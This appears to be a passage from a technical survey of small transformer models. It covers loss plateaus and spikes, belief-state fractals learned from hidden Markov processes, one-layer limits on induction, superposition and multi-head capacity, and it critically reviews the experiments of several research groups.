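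Much of this variation comes from the initial weights. Odonnat and colleagues compared attention patterns before training and after 1,000 epochs and found them very similar, except at the late positions, which the trained head had learned to ignore. Mahajne and Moldwin's model, trained from a single seed, may also retain patterns from its initial weights.

Some runs fail. Odonnat and colleagues trained 20 models for each of several embedding dimensions d and counted accuracy above 90% on unseen sequences as success. Every model succeeded at d = 8 and above, but some failed at d = 2. The successful models had more active MLP neurons than the failed ones. This could mean the task needs many neurons, as Odonnat and colleagues suggest, but a failed run may also have few active neurons because its MLP never received clusters worth separating.

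### Two drops in the loss

The loss stays almost flat at first and then falls in two stages. Odonnat and colleagues matched each stage to a change in the drawings.

The clusters form at the first drop in the loss. Before that, the weights seem to wander without direction. They then all move quickly into an arrangement that changes little with later training. Odonnat and colleagues compare the earlier period to being stuck near a saddle point, where the gradient is almost zero although the loss could still fall in some direction. The size of the gradient supports this, since it peaks when the loss drops.

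The task makes a long plateau likely. When p = 2, knowing four of the five relevant tokens doesn't help predict the answer, because the fifth can always reverse it. A head that attends to only some of the right positions therefore does no better than guessing, and the loss only weakly reinforces attention to those positions.

The second drop comes soon after the first, or at the same time, and corresponds to the MLP learning the right answer for each cluster. The MLP's weights change steadily during this stage, without the sudden reorganisation of the first, but its decision boundaries move a great deal.

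The length of the plateau is hard to predict. With a fixed seed, small changes to the batch size, learning rate or number of hidden neurons could move the accuracy after 1,000 epochs anywhere between chance and 100%. Averages over 100 seeds varied more smoothly. A single run may therefore fail only because the model has not yet left the plateau.

*What Happens During the Loss Plateau?* reports a similar order of events in other shallow transformers trained on algorithmic tasks. Slow learning of the attention pattern was also a main reason for the delay in those models. During the plateau, the internal vectors of different tokens became nearly parallel, and the model had often already learned part of the solution.

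Odonnat and colleagues also offer a theoretical explanation for the shape of the loss curve. They prove that the size of the gradient is at most √E times a factor that depends on the weights, where E is the average distance between the predicted and true probabilities. As the model improves, E shrinks and the bound tightens, which fits the slower progress late in training. But the bound doesn't explain the plateau, where the gradient is almost zero, because a model that guesses between two tokens has an E of 0.5, which leaves the bound loose. The proof also treats the token and position embeddings as fixed, whereas the trained model learns them and its clusters depend on them.

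A second theorem states that clustering heads are points where the gradient vanishes. This is a weak guarantee because every term of the gradient contains the difference between predicted and true probabilities, so the gradient also vanishes at any solution that predicts perfectly. Odonnat and colleagues note that the theorem does not show that training will reach such a point.

### From two tokens to three

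The number of possible sequences is p^12, so the task quickly gets harder as p grows. There are 531,441 sequences for p = 3, and the 2,048 training sequences cover at most 0.4% of them. With this amount of data, models trained from scratch for 1,000 epochs learned nothing when p was greater than 4.

But the two invariances are the same for every p, so Odonnat and colleagues trained models on p = 2 for 1,000 epochs, added an embedding for the token 2, and continued on p = 3 for another 1,000. Over 250 runs, these models were more accurate on average than models trained only on p = 3. Some of the advantage may come from the longer training. Comparing the transferred models with each other avoids this problem, because they all trained equally long. Only models that had formed six clusters by the end of the first stage reached 100% accuracy on unseen sequences.

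This suggests that the head is what transfers, although seeds that led to six clusters may have been favourable in other ways. Copying only the head and the position embeddings into an otherwise new model would help separate the two explanations.

In one transferred model that Odonnat and colleagues plotted, the final arrangement was still close to the one learned for p = 2. The head attended mainly to the 0s and 1s among the first five tokens and much less to the 2s. It also attended somewhat to positions 7 and 10, and the value matrix corrected for this.

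The head neglects one token because a circle has at most two points with the same dot product with q, so in two dimensions a head can give equal weight to two different tokens but not three. The ideal solution with equal weights is therefore possible at p = 2 but requires a third dimension at p = 3. The counts can still be recovered from unequal weights, provided that no token's weight is zero. If the head attended only to the 0s and 1s among the first five tokens, "0 2 2 2 2" and "0 0 2 2 2" would give the same s, although their sums are 2 and 0 modulo 3.

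Odonnat, Bouaziz and Cabannes (2025) apply this result in *Easing Optimization Paths*, using their knowledge of the circuit to design a curriculum, an order of training tasks that makes learning more efficient.

### Why the loss spikes

After the model has learned the task, its loss sometimes jumps by several orders of magnitude and then recovers. Because the sandbox draws the model before and after each jump, Odonnat and colleagues could trace individual jumps to two causes.

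Normalisation keeps only a vector's direction, and near the origin a small step can change that direction completely. The optimiser computes its step from the gradient at the current point, which doesn't show how soon the direction will change. For example, moving a vector straight towards the origin has no effect on its normalised version until the step is longer than the vector, at which point the normalised version jumps to the opposite side of the circle.

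To prevent this, Odonnat and colleagues propose replacing x/|x| with

f(x) = σ(|x|) x/|x|

where σ is a smooth function that is 0 at zero and 1 for all lengths of at least 1. Long vectors still land on the circle, while short ones stay near the origin. The table shows the effect of a step of length 0.2, using σ(r) = 3r² − 2r³ for lengths below 1. The last two columns give the distance that the normalised vector moves.

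| Before | After | Plain normalisation | Smoothed |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) | (2, 0.2) | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| (0.1, 0) | (0.1, 0.2) | 1.05 | 0.12 |
| (0.1, 0) | (−0.1, 0) | 2.00 | 0.06 |

The drawback is that vectors shorter than 1 no longer lie on the circle, so their length matters again. Odonnat and colleagues propose the smoothing for later work and report no training runs with it.

The MLP is the other cause. In one run, the vectors s moved only slightly between epochs 642 and 643, but some of them were close to a decision boundary and ended up on the wrong side. Because the vectors form clusters, a small shift can cause many errors at once. If the cluster with two 1s crosses a boundary, the model suddenly gets 31% of all sequences wrong.

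The steeper the MLP, the more a small movement in its input changes its output. A single active neuron with an input weight of 6 and an output weight of 6 multiplies a movement by 36, so a shift of 0.05 changes the output by 1.8. A hundred neurons that point the same way, with input and output weights of 0.6, have the same effect. Odonnat and colleagues found both patterns, a few heavy weights and many small correlated ones, and suggest regularisation or a larger MLP to address them. Some steepness is unavoidable at d = 2, because the MLP's output has to switch five times within a narrow range of directions.

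The abstract of the 2026 version, retitled *A Mechanistic Study of Transformers Training Dynamics*, attributes the spikes only to the normalisation layers. The drawings of epochs 642 and 643 are good evidence that something else also contributes.

### Tests beyond two dimensions

Odonnat and colleagues repeated parts of the study with wider embeddings in one-layer models. At d = 3 and d = 64, the loss drops and spikes again coincided with large gradients. This is consistent with the explanations from the two-dimensional model but does not confirm them, because a large gradient accompanies a spike whatever its cause. The d = 3 run they use to illustrate the loss drops stayed below 60% accuracy, so it is very unlikely to have passed through both stages of learning.

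Better evidence for the role of normalisation comes from language models. In *Spike No More*, Takase, Kiyono and colleagues (2023) found that the derivative of LayerNorm in pre-norm transformers is about 1 divided by the standard deviation of its input's coordinates. Short inputs therefore produce large gradients, as in the sandbox. A common initialisation for large models gives the embeddings a standard deviation of √(2/(5d)). For d = 4,096 this is about 0.01, which makes the derivative about 100.

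Takase and colleagues keep the input vectors long instead of smoothing the function. Multiplying the embeddings by √d raises their standard deviation to 0.63 and lowers the derivative to 1.6. Applying LayerNorm to the embeddings has a similar effect on the layers that follow. In models with 350 million and 1.7 billion parameters, both changes prevented loss spikes. Without them, the loss of the larger model exploded after about 13,000 steps.

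The sandbox model also normalises its embeddings, but its loss still spikes. One difference is that its first normalisation acts directly on the learned sums e_i, which can become short at any time during training. Its second normalisation acts on an average, which is short whenever the values cancel. For instance, if 0 and 1 had opposite values of length 1, three 0s and two 1s would give an s of length 0.2. Takase and colleagues' experiments therefore support the explanation given for why short vectors are dangerous in the sandbox, but they did not test the proposed smoothing.

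Spikes in deep models can also have causes that a one-layer model lacks. *Foundation Models for Discovery and Exploration in Chemical Space* (2025) reports that spikes in the training of MIST, a family of chemistry models, never occurred with fewer than 10 layers and became more likely with depth. Unlike in the sandbox, the loss did not recover by itself. The developers suspected that the matrices of the intermediate layers had degraded. They stopped the spikes by switching to pre-norm and lowering β2, which makes the Adam optimiser adapt faster to changes in gradient size. Because they made both changes together, the result doesn't show how much the change in normalisation helped.

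## Predicting a hidden process: geometry derived before training

The six clusters of the sandbox model follow from its task, so one can work them out before training. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) made a far more detailed prediction of this kind in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*. They used the process that generates the training data to calculate how a trained transformer should arrange all possible inputs internally. For one process, the predicted arrangement is a fractal.

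### Beliefs about a hidden state

A hidden Markov process moves at random between states that an observer cannot see and emits a token at each step. The Mess3 process has three states and three tokens. At each step it stays in its state with probability 0.9 or moves to either of the other two with probability 0.05 each. It then emits the token that matches its current state (A for state 1, B for state 2 and C for state 3) with probability 0.85, or either of the other two tokens with probability 0.075 each.

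An observer who knows these rules but sees only the tokens can still calculate a probability for each hidden state. These probabilities form the observer's belief state. Let T^(z) be the matrix whose entry in row i and column j is the probability that the process moves from state i to state j and emits token z. When the observer sees z, Bayes' rule changes the belief η (a row vector) to

η′ = η T^(z) / (η T^(z) **1**)

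The denominator is the probability of seeing z, and dividing by it makes the new belief sum to one.

For Mess3, the observer first accounts for the possible move by replacing each state's probability b with 0.05 + 0.85b. The observer then multiplies the result by 0.85 for the state that prefers the observed token and by 0.075 for the other two, and divides each product by the sum of all three. The table shows these updates for the sequence "A B".

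| Step | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any token | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| Belief after A | 0.850 | 0.075 | 0.075 |
| After the possible move | 0.773 | 0.114 | 0.114 |
| Multiplied by the probability of B | 0.058 | 0.097 | 0.009 |
| Belief after A B | 0.355 | 0.593 | 0.052 |

A second A instead of the B would have raised the probability of state 1 to 0.975. The order also matters, because "B A" leaves state 1 most likely. The belief contains everything in the past that helps predict the future, so an ideal predictor can treat two sequences with the same belief identically.

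### Why the reachable beliefs form a fractal

Three probabilities that sum to one specify a point in a triangle. Each corner represents certainty about one state, and the centre represents complete ignorance.

Each token maps the whole triangle to a smaller triangle near one corner. Whatever the observer believed before, the probability of state 1 is at least 37% after an A, and the same holds for state 2 after a B and state 3 after a C. So no belief after the first token can lie in the middle of the triangle, where all three probabilities are below 37%. The next token copies this gap into each of the three smaller triangles, the one after that copies it into nine, and so on. The copies are distorted and overlap a little.

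Mathematicians call such a set of repeatedly applied maps an iterated function system. *Divergent Predictive States* (Jurgens and Crutchfield, 2021) gives a simpler example with two hidden states, where the beliefs lie on a line segment. Each update shrinks the segment towards one end, and the reachable beliefs form the Cantor set, the set left after removing the middle third of a segment, then the middle third of each remaining piece, and so on forever. A process with only two or three states can therefore require a predictor to distinguish infinitely many beliefs.

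### Finding the triangle in 64 dimensions

Shai and colleagues trained a transformer on Mess3 sequences to predict the next token. Its vocabulary and sequence length are tiny, but it is larger than the other toy models in most respects:

| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| Layers | 4 |
| Heads per layer | 1 |
| Head dimension | 8 |
| Embedding dimension | 64 |
| MLP width | 256 |
| Vocabulary | 3 |
| Sequence length | 10 |
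| Normalisation | LayerNorm |

Training took a million steps, each with 64 new sequences. The theory specifies which two-dimensional shape to look for in the 64-dimensional residual stream. For every possible input, Shai and colleagues recorded the final residual stream vector a and calculated the correct belief b. They then used linear regression to find the matrix W and vector c that brought Wa + c closest to b.

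The resulting picture closely resembled the predicted fractal. The mean squared error was about 0.0004 before the final LayerNorm and 0.0003 after it, so the LayerNorm's projection and rescaling did not destroy the shape. An error of 0.0004 means the probabilities were typically off by about 0.02, or two percentage points. There are 88,572 sequences of one to ten tokens, and the regression has only 195 adjustable numbers, so it could not have produced the fractal from unrelated vectors.

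Two controls confirm this. Shai and colleagues fitted the regression to a random 20% of the inputs and tested it on the rest, where the error was similar. They also shuffled the beliefs among the inputs, which kept the fractal as the target but removed its connection to the vectors. The regression then mapped every input to the centre of the triangle.

### Beliefs that the next token does not reveal

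Mess3 cannot show whether the network represents beliefs or only next-token probabilities. The probability that the next token is A equals 0.114 + 0.659b, where b is the current probability of state 1, and the same formula holds for the other tokens and their corresponding states. The next-token probabilities therefore form a smaller copy of the fractal that the beliefs form.

Shai and colleagues separated the two with another process, RRXOR. It emits two random bits, then a 1 if they differ or a 0 if they match, and starts again. It has five hidden states, two tokens and 36 possible beliefs. If an observer knows that the last token was the first random bit of a group, the next token is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whatever that bit was, but the observer has to remember the bit to predict the token after that.

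A network of the same design kept such distinctions. Distances between the beliefs read from it closely matched the distances between the correct beliefs (R² = 0.95, where 1 is a perfect match), but poorly matched the distances between next-token predictions (R² = 0.31). However, the regression worked only when Shai and colleagues joined the vectors from all layers; even the last layer was not enough by itself.

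Their explanation is that the last layer needs only the next-token probabilities, so it can discard the other distinctions. This is reasonable, but it makes the theory harder to refute, because the theory does not predict which layers should contain the beliefs. A regression on several layers also has more input variables. Moreover, a network need not represent beliefs linearly to succeed. Shai and colleagues mention a hand-built transformer that solves RRXOR perfectly without doing so.

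### How the fit changes in training

Early in training, the regression produced a blurred version of the fractal triangle, and the details sharpened as the prediction loss fell.

In *Structure and Scale in Simplicial Sequence Modelling*, Farrugia-Roberts (2026) repeated the Mess3 experiment with 16 seeds and ten times as many training steps. Both the error in the beliefs and the gap to the best possible prediction loss shrank roughly as power laws, so each tenfold increase in training reduced each quantity by a roughly constant factor. This correlation does not show that better beliefs caused the better predictions.

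In a single run of 100 million steps, the error in the beliefs fell, then eventually rose again and began to level off. Farrugia-Roberts suggests that a transformer of limited size cannot represent the exact beliefs, so training passes close to the ideal arrangement on its way to a slightly different one. A simple formula based on this idea reproduced the fall, rise and plateau, but not the measured values.

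### How one attention layer limits the update

Bayes' rule updates beliefs one token at a time, because each new belief depends on the previous one. An attention layer processes all positions in parallel, so a single layer can't follow this procedure. In *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025) worked out what a single layer could compute instead and tested the prediction on one-layer transformers with 64 dimensions. They varied two properties of Mess3: the probability m of moving to each of the other states, and the probability α that a state emits its preferred token.

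A head adds up one contribution from each position. The closest equivalent to Bayes' rule is to treat each token as if it were the only one the observer had seen, and add the resulting corrections:

r_i = π + Σ_j (1 − 3m)^(i−j) (c_j − π)

Here π is the belief before any token, and c_j is the belief at position j given only the token there. The sum runs over all positions up to i. The factor 1 − 3m describes how quickly old evidence loses value as the hidden state changes. The table compares this parallel update with Bayes' rule for α = 0.6 and m = 0.15, where the factor is 0.55.

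| Sequence | Bayes' rule | Parallel update |
|---|---|---|
| A B | 0.316, 0.513, 0.171 | 0.347, 0.527, 0.127 |
| A A | 0.735, 0.133, 0.133 | 0.747, 0.127, 0.127 |
| Ten As | 0.818, 0.091, 0.091 | 0.924, 0.038, 0.038 |

Under Bayes' rule, an A has less effect if the observer already expected it. The parallel update gives every A the same initial weight, so it overcounts repeated evidence. With the probabilities Shai and colleagues used, two As would give state 1 a "probability" of 1.29, putting the resulting point outside the triangle.

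The parallel update also produces a fractal, but a more regular one. Each additional token shrinks the whole figure by the factor 1 − 3m and shifts it towards one of the three corners, so the copies have exactly the same shape, whereas Bayes' rule bends them. If the factor is one half, the result is the Sierpinski triangle, which is made of three half-size copies of itself.

Piotrowski and colleagues found both figures in the trained networks, the regular one after attention and the bent one after the MLP. As the formula requires, the head's value vectors formed three clusters, one per token, pointing to the corners of a triangle, and its attention weights hardly depended on the tokens and were multiplied by about 1 − 3m with each step back. The figures were principal component projections, which use no information about the correct beliefs, so they are better evidence than a regression fitted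 to a known shape.

The match was closest for α between 0.2 and 0.6 and gradually worsened outside that range. The embeddings at the first two positions pointed opposite to the predicted direction, and Piotrowski and colleagues do not know why. They also have no formula for how the MLP bends the first figure into the second.

The theory also predicts how many heads the network needs. If m is greater than 1/3, 1 − 3m is negative and the process tends to leave its current state, so an A one step ago is evidence against state 1 now. At m = 0.5, an A's contribution has the factors 1, −0.5, 0.25 and −0.125 at successive steps. Attention weights cannot be negative, so one head cannot alternate between adding and subtracting the same value, but two heads can if their value vectors point in opposite directions and they attend to alternate positions. In the experiments, networks with one head formed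 an incomplete figure and predicted worse, and a second head fixed both problems. Adhikari's name-choosing model needed a second head for a similar reason.

### Shapes that could have been wrong

Muşat found circles and grids, and Mahajne and Moldwin found a ladder of positions, in plots of trained models, and the explanations came afterwards. This approach can reveal unexpected shapes, but researchers could have found some explanation for almost any orderly arrangement. When a theory predicts, before training, where each input will be represented, a different arrangement is evidence against the theory, as it is for the embeddings at the first two positions. However, a regression onto the expected shape reveals nothing about the rest of the network. In one of Piotrowski and colleagues' models, it took three dimensions to account for 98% of the variance in the final vectors, although the triangle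 has only two.

A prediction is more informative if a rival theory predicts something else. In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) derived two possible geometries for the same data. They ran five independent processes side by side, each with a three-dimensional space of hidden states, and combined their outputs into a single token from a vocabulary of 433. Nothing in the tokens indicated that there were five processes. A network could represent one joint belief about all five, which needs 3⁵ − 1 = 242 dimensions, or five separate beliefs, which need 5 × 2 = 10.

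Eleven dimensions accounted for 95% of the variance in the trained four-layer transformer's vectors. The predicted number was 10 for separate beliefs and 135 for a joint belief. The main model had only 120 dimensions, too few for the full joint belief, but models with 480 dimensions gave similar results.

The researchers then replaced some tokens with random ones. An observer can't tell which tokens are genuine, so evidence about one process now affects beliefs about the others, and tracking each process separately loses information. The networks still compressed their vectors to about ten dimensions within a few hundred steps. With more noise, they later used more dimensions and predicted better. Training seems to favour separate beliefs at first, even when they are not the best solution.

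### What a linear fit leaves open

A regression can succeed because the inputs already contain the answer. In *Markovian Circuit Tracing*, Abdullah X (2026) trained two-layer transformers on processes with four hidden states and six tokens, and compared them with two baselines. The table shows the error in the beliefs read from each source, measured as Kullback–Leibler divergence (zero is a perfect match).

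| Source of the beliefs | Tokens reveal the state clearly | Tokens reveal it less clearly |
|---|---|---|
| Trained transformer | 0.029 | 0.025 |
| Untrained transformer | 0.032 | 0.025 |
| The last four tokens | 0.027 | 0.011 |

Recent tokens largely determine the belief, and even random weights preserve information about those tokens, so the geometry could appear without training. The 2024 shuffling control does not rule this out, because it tests only whether the vectors have any connection to the beliefs. The better evidence that the Mess3 network learned its geometry is that the fractal's fine details sharpened during training.

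The network might also contain the beliefs without using them. Emneby, Yocum and Allen tested this on the original Mess3 network in *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026). They used the regression in reverse to change the final vector so that it should represent a different belief, then checked whether the next-token probabilities changed accordingly. They compared ordinary regression with ridge regression, which penalises large weights, and with directions trained specifically to steer the output.

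| Method | Error in reading beliefs | Error after steering |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary regression | 0.00009 | 0.214 |
| Ridge regression | 0.0040 | 0.0020 |
| Directions trained for steering | 0.0032 | 0.0019 |

Ordinary regression decoded the beliefs most accurately, but steering with it had almost no effect. It placed 91.5% of its squared weight on a single direction in which the vectors barely vary. This may be the direction in which the final LayerNorm removes all variation except rounding errors. Ridge regression avoids such directions, and steering with it mostly worked, although Emneby and colleagues used the steering results to choose the strength of its penalty.

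So the network does use something close to a belief, but the triangle is visibly distorted in the directions that control its output. Some distortion is expected, because logits correspond to log probabilities, while the undistorted triangle is linear in the probabilities. The clearest picture of the fractal is therefore not the most accurate picture of what the network uses.

A good fit also doesn't identify the hidden states or the method of calculation. Many different hidden Markov processes generate the same sequences with the same probabilities, and a network is trained only on the sequences. According to *Neural networks leverage nominally quantum and post-quantum representations* (2025), the geometry depends only on those probabilities, and it also appears in recurrent networks, which process one token at a time and can update a belief step by step.

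Mohammadpour and Franke (2026), in *Small transformers track Bayesian evidence for latent common causes*, combined a prediction from theory with interventions and a test on new cases. Their data consist of groups of three tokens, a parent and two children, in random order. Each token has a value of plus or minus, and each child matches its parent with a fixed probability. If that probability is 0.8, two plus children make a plus parent 94% likely, while one plus and one minus leave it at 50%. For one of the three sets of tokens, the 45 models never learned to predict the parent from both children.

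The models still made fairly good predictions for that set, though worse than for the others. After attention, the residual stream contained only a coarse category of belief, which the final LayerNorm turned into an approximate probability. When Mohammadpour and Franke changed the internal belief, the predictions changed as Bayes' rule requires.

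## What the models share and what each simplification removes

The eight models in the tables below differ several hundredfold in width, but all except one have a single layer. Where researchers trained several versions, the tables describe the main ones.

| Model | Layers | Heads | d | N | S | Normalisation | MLP width |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elhage and colleagues | 1 | 12 | 768 | about 50,000 | 2,048 | LayerNorm | none |
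| Qi and Zhong | 1 | 1 | 56 | 11 to 16 | up to about 20 | none | none |
| Adhikari | 1 | 2 | 8 | 8 | 5 | none | none |
| Torus model, from *Visualizing small Attention-only Transformers* | 1 | 3 | 3 | 5 | 2 | LayerNorm on token embeddings | none |
| Mahajne and Moldwin | 1 | 1 | 2 | 12 | 8 | none | 32 |
| Muşat | 1 | fixed attention | 2 | 17 | 2 | none | 32 |
| Odonnat and colleagues | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 or 3 | 12 | RMSNorm before attention and MLP | varied |
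| Shai and colleagues | 4 | 1 | 64 | 2 or 3 | 10 | LayerNorm | 256 |

| Model | Task | What the analysis explained | Seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elhage and colleagues | Predict text | Which earlier tokens raise which predictions | single models |
| Qi and Zhong | Sort a list | A formula that the head approximates | single models |
| Adhikari | Choose the unrepeated name | The roles of the two heads, in part | single models |
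| Torus model | Recall 25 random answers | Each step, but no algorithm | several |
| Mahajne and Moldwin | Find the last even number | Embeddings and attention, but not the MLP | 1 |
| Muşat | Add modulo 17 | The shape of the embeddings and a possible cause | 100 per setting |
| Odonnat and colleagues | Add five of twelve tokens | How the head groups inputs, and why the loss spikes | 20 to 250 per experiment |
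| Shai and colleagues | Predict a hidden process | Where each input lies, but not how the model puts it there | 16 in Farrugia-Roberts's repeat |

In most of these models, attention either finds a particular position and copies what is there, as in the last-even model and most of the heads Elhage and colleagues studied, or adds up contributions from many positions for a later step to interpret. Adding up produced the more elaborate shapes, including the circles of modular addition, the six clusters of the sandbox model and the fractal. Copying requires less of the embeddings, which only have to separate the tokens a head should find from those it should ignore, and keep the tokens it should find distinct from one another.

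The number of seeds limits any comparison. Most of Muşat's runs did not form a circle, so someone who trained only one model would probably have reported a grid or an irregular arrangement.

### Why some drawings were readable

In the structured tasks, a rule gives many inputs the same answer, so a model can discard most of the differences between them. The sandbox model needs to distinguish only six counts among 4,096 sequences, and the last-even model can treat all odd numbers alike. In a drawing, inputs that a model treats alike appear bunched together. The torus model has much less to discard. Two of its tokens would be interchangeable in the first position only if all five of their answers matched, which has a probability of 1 in 3,125.

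*Context Staircase* (2026) offers some evidence of how a task's structure gets into the embeddings. It compares the embeddings of numbers with their "label signatures", which summarise the answers that occur with each number. If a model adds numbers from 0 to 9, for example, 3 occurs with the answers 3 to 12 and 4 with the answers 4 to 13, so they share nine answers, while 3 and 9 share only four. Early in training, the embeddings developed much the same order as the signatures.

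The match weakened later, when the embeddings for ordinary addition separated odd numbers from even ones. For modular addition, the comparison is uninformative from the start, because every number occurs with every answer equally often. The numbers still formed a ring in which neighbours were 19 apart, so the ring must come from how pairs of numbers combine.

A random table has neither kind of regularity. Two tokens have similar answers only by chance, and the answers to some pairs give no information about the rest. But Ravfogel and colleagues found a readable arrangement for random facts in a model with more dimensions, so randomness was not the torus model's only obstacle.

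### One layer: no head can use another's output

All the heads in a layer take the same vectors as input. In a one-layer model, these are the embeddings, so the key at a position can reflect the token there and its place in the sequence, but not the token before it. The model therefore has no simple way to find a token by its context.

An induction head finds an earlier copy of the current token and predicts whatever followed it. It predicts B after "A B C D A" and D after "C B A D A". But B and D are in the same positions in both sequences, so in a one-layer model the final A divides its attention between them in the same ratio both times.

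Two layers with one head each can solve the problem. In the first layer, every position attends to the one before it and adds a copy of that token to its residual stream, so the vector at B also encodes the A before it. In the second layer, the query of the final A matches this information, and the head copies B. *How Transformers Get Rich* (2024) proves that two such layers are enough for the basic task, even without MLPs. In its construction, the first head needs only relative positions and the second needs only dot products between tokens.

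The last-even model needs only one layer because being even is a property of the token itself. If the task were instead to output the token that followed the last even number, the key at each position would have to contain information about the preceding token, and the model would face the same difficulty.

Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024), in *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task*, calculated how large a one-layer model would have to be. For a sequence of n tokens, let h be the number of heads, m the embedding dimension and p the number of bits with which the model stores each number. They prove that

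h × m × p = Ω(n)

which means that the product must grow at least in proportion to n. A two-layer model needs only a fixed number of heads and dimensions, and a precision that grows as the logarithm of n.

The proof uses a problem about communication. Alice has k bits, and Bob wants to know one of them. If only Alice can send a message and she doesn't know which bit Bob wants, she has to send at least k bits. Now suppose that they write a sequence together. Alice's bits occupy every second place. In front of each one Bob writes a 0, except in front of the bit he wants, where he writes a question mark. The sequence ends with another question mark. If Alice's bits are 1, 0 and 1 and Bob wants the second, the sequence is

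0 1 ? 0 0 1 ?

The earlier question mark is followed by 0, so a model that solves the induction task outputs the bit that Bob wants.

In a one-layer model, each head's output at the last position is a weighted average over all the tokens. The query comes from the final question mark, which both Alice and Bob know, so Alice can calculate the average of her own tokens' values and their total weight without knowing what Bob wrote. She sends these numbers for every head, which takes a number of bits proportional to h × m × p. Bob adds the contribution of his own tokens, completes the calculation and learns his bit. The message must therefore contain at least k = (n − 1)/2 bits.

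A larger MLP would not help, because Bob can run the MLP himself after he has combined the averages. The argument fails with a second attention layer, because after the first layer the vectors at Alice's positions also depend on Bob's tokens, so she can't calculate her part alone.

The theorem shows that no one-layer model of fixed size can perform induction on sequences of every length, but it is much less restrictive for any particular length. At 16 bits per number, the 12 heads of Elhage and colleagues' one-layer model together output more than 12,000 bits at each position, while Alice has only about 1,000 bits in a sequence of 2,048 tokens. So the theorem doesn't rule out induction in a model of that size, let alone in a toy model with a dozen positions.

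Training seems to be the more immediate obstacle. Sanford and colleagues cite 2023 experiments in which Alberto Bietti and colleagues found it difficult to train one-layer transformers on an induction task that two-layer transformers could learn. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) describes a two-layer model that reached 99.99% accuracy after its loss fell suddenly as induction heads formed. When the researchers removed the first-layer heads' direct effect on the output but left the second layer's attention patterns and values unchanged, accuracy fell only to 99.98%. By the end of training, the first-layer heads mattered almost entirely through their effect on the second layer. Earlier in training, they had also improved the output directly, possibly through skip-trigrams. A one-layer toy can show only this kind of direct contribution.

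Harder versions of the induction task require a match with the last k tokens instead of just one. *What One Cannot, Two Can* (2025) proves that two layers are enough for any k, whereas earlier constructions with one head per layer used three. According to *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025), similar communication arguments show that a one-layer transformer also can't check whether brackets are correctly nested unless its size grows with sequence length.

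### Few dimensions: shapes that come from crowding

A space with d dimensions fits at most d directions at right angles to one another. If a model has to represent more features than that, some of their directions must overlap, which researchers call superposition. For example, five features can be spaced evenly in a plane, 72° apart. A feature with strength 1 then also registers as 0.31 along each neighbour's direction and −0.81 along the other two.

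These five directions form a regular pentagon, which looks just like a circle learned for addition modulo 5. But five unrelated tokens could also form a pentagon just from being spread apart. The order of the points helps to distinguish the two explanations. Five tokens can form a ring in 12 different orders, not counting rotations and reflections, and two of these fit addition modulo 5. One random ring in six would therefore look like a learned solution. With 17 tokens, only eight of about ten trillion orders fit addition modulo 17.

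The task almost certainly determines the order of the numbers on Muşat's circles, and the bottleneck limits each model to one circle. Crowding may partly explain the grids.

A bottleneck can also make a model harder to understand. In *Higher Embedding Dimension Creates a Stronger World Model*, Bhalla, Fan and colleagues (2025) trained 475 small transformers, with 2 to 128 dimensions, to sort lists by swapping neighbouring numbers. Each model had one attention head followed by a linear layer. The lists were permutations of 6 or 8 numbers. Training used reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 for the move that sorted the list and a penalty of 0.001 for every other move. The input did not indicate which tokens stood for larger numbers.

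Many of the models came to use a similar method. The attention scores at the last position gave each number a value that tended to increase with its size. The model then usually swapped the neighbours with the largest gap between their values. In the list 2 5 1 4 3 6, for instance, it would swap 5 and 1. Bhalla and colleagues measured how closely each model followed this method:

| Measure | 6 numbers | 8 numbers |
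|---|---|---|
| Models with perfect accuracy, when d was above 16 | 99.2% | 37.4% |
| Pairs of numbers in the right order in the attention scores, when d was large | 87% | 78% |
| Moves that swapped the pair with the largest gap | 76.2% | 76.8% |
| Moves that swapped one of the two pairs with the largest gaps | 94.0% | 92.5% |

The last three rows include only accurate models for lists of 8 and nearly all models for lists of 6, since almost all of those were accurate.

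Accuracy on the shorter lists levelled off at about 6 dimensions, but the ordering of the attention scores kept improving until about 30. In the smallest models, only about half the pairs were in the right order, as random scores would give. A model with few dimensions can thus sort correctly without using the readable method. This is a problem for two-dimensional toys, because reducing d makes every vector visible but may also make the computation less orderly.

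However, the measurements test only one proposed method, and the smaller models may have used another that is just as simple. The measure of order also counts a reversed ranking as wrong, although it would contain the same information. An average near 50% could therefore result from some models ranking upwards and others downwards.

Bhalla and colleagues also describe a "local greedy trap", in which small models fix the most obvious local error when they should temporarily make the order worse. This explanation is doubtful, because sorting by neighbouring swaps never requires making the order worse. Swapping two misordered neighbours always reduces the number of misordered pairs by one.

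### Few heads: less interference to manage

Some of the toy models needed a second head to subtract what the first had added. Crowded embeddings may also help explain why large models have so many heads. Adler (2025) gives this reason in *A Capacity-Based Rationale for Multi-Head Attention*, and it applies even if each token has to attend to only one other.

Adler considers N items, each with one partner that its query must pick out from any selection of the items. The embeddings are fixed random vectors with d coordinates. If d is much smaller than N, these vectors overlap, so an item's query also partly matches the keys of the wrong items. Adler asks how large the total key dimension, H × d_h, must be for the right partner always to be distinguishable from the other items.

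Adler proves that the total number of key dimensions must grow at least in proportion to (N/d) log N, and gives a construction that achieves this with N/d heads. Each head handles only d of the items and is designed to ignore the others, so it picks up less interference. With only one head, the same construction needs N/d times as many key dimensions, or eight times as many for 256 items in 32 dimensions. Another single-head construction might need fewer, since this comparison doesn't prove a limit for all single-head designs.

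The main theory uses a simplified form of attention that takes the highest score from any head, without a softmax. In experiments with this version, the smallest sufficient total was about 1.19 × (N/d) log N, and the best number of heads rose with N/d. Adler then made the model more realistic by adding the softmax, then values, and finally training a complete one-layer transformer with GPT-2's token embeddings. Splitting the same total among several heads still helped, but the advantage depended on crowding. When the task was to retrieve a value for one of 64 items, a single head with 16 dimensions stopped improving while its error was still high, but a single head with 32 dimensions was competitive.

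The last-even model has 12 tokens in two dimensions but needs only one head. It avoids most of the interference because a plus sign attends to even numbers as a group, so the model doesn't have to store a separate partner for each token. Its embeddings are also learned, so training can move tokens apart where they would interfere, whereas Adler's embeddings are fixed. A toy task with only one or two relations between tokens therefore can't show how heads divide up many relations.

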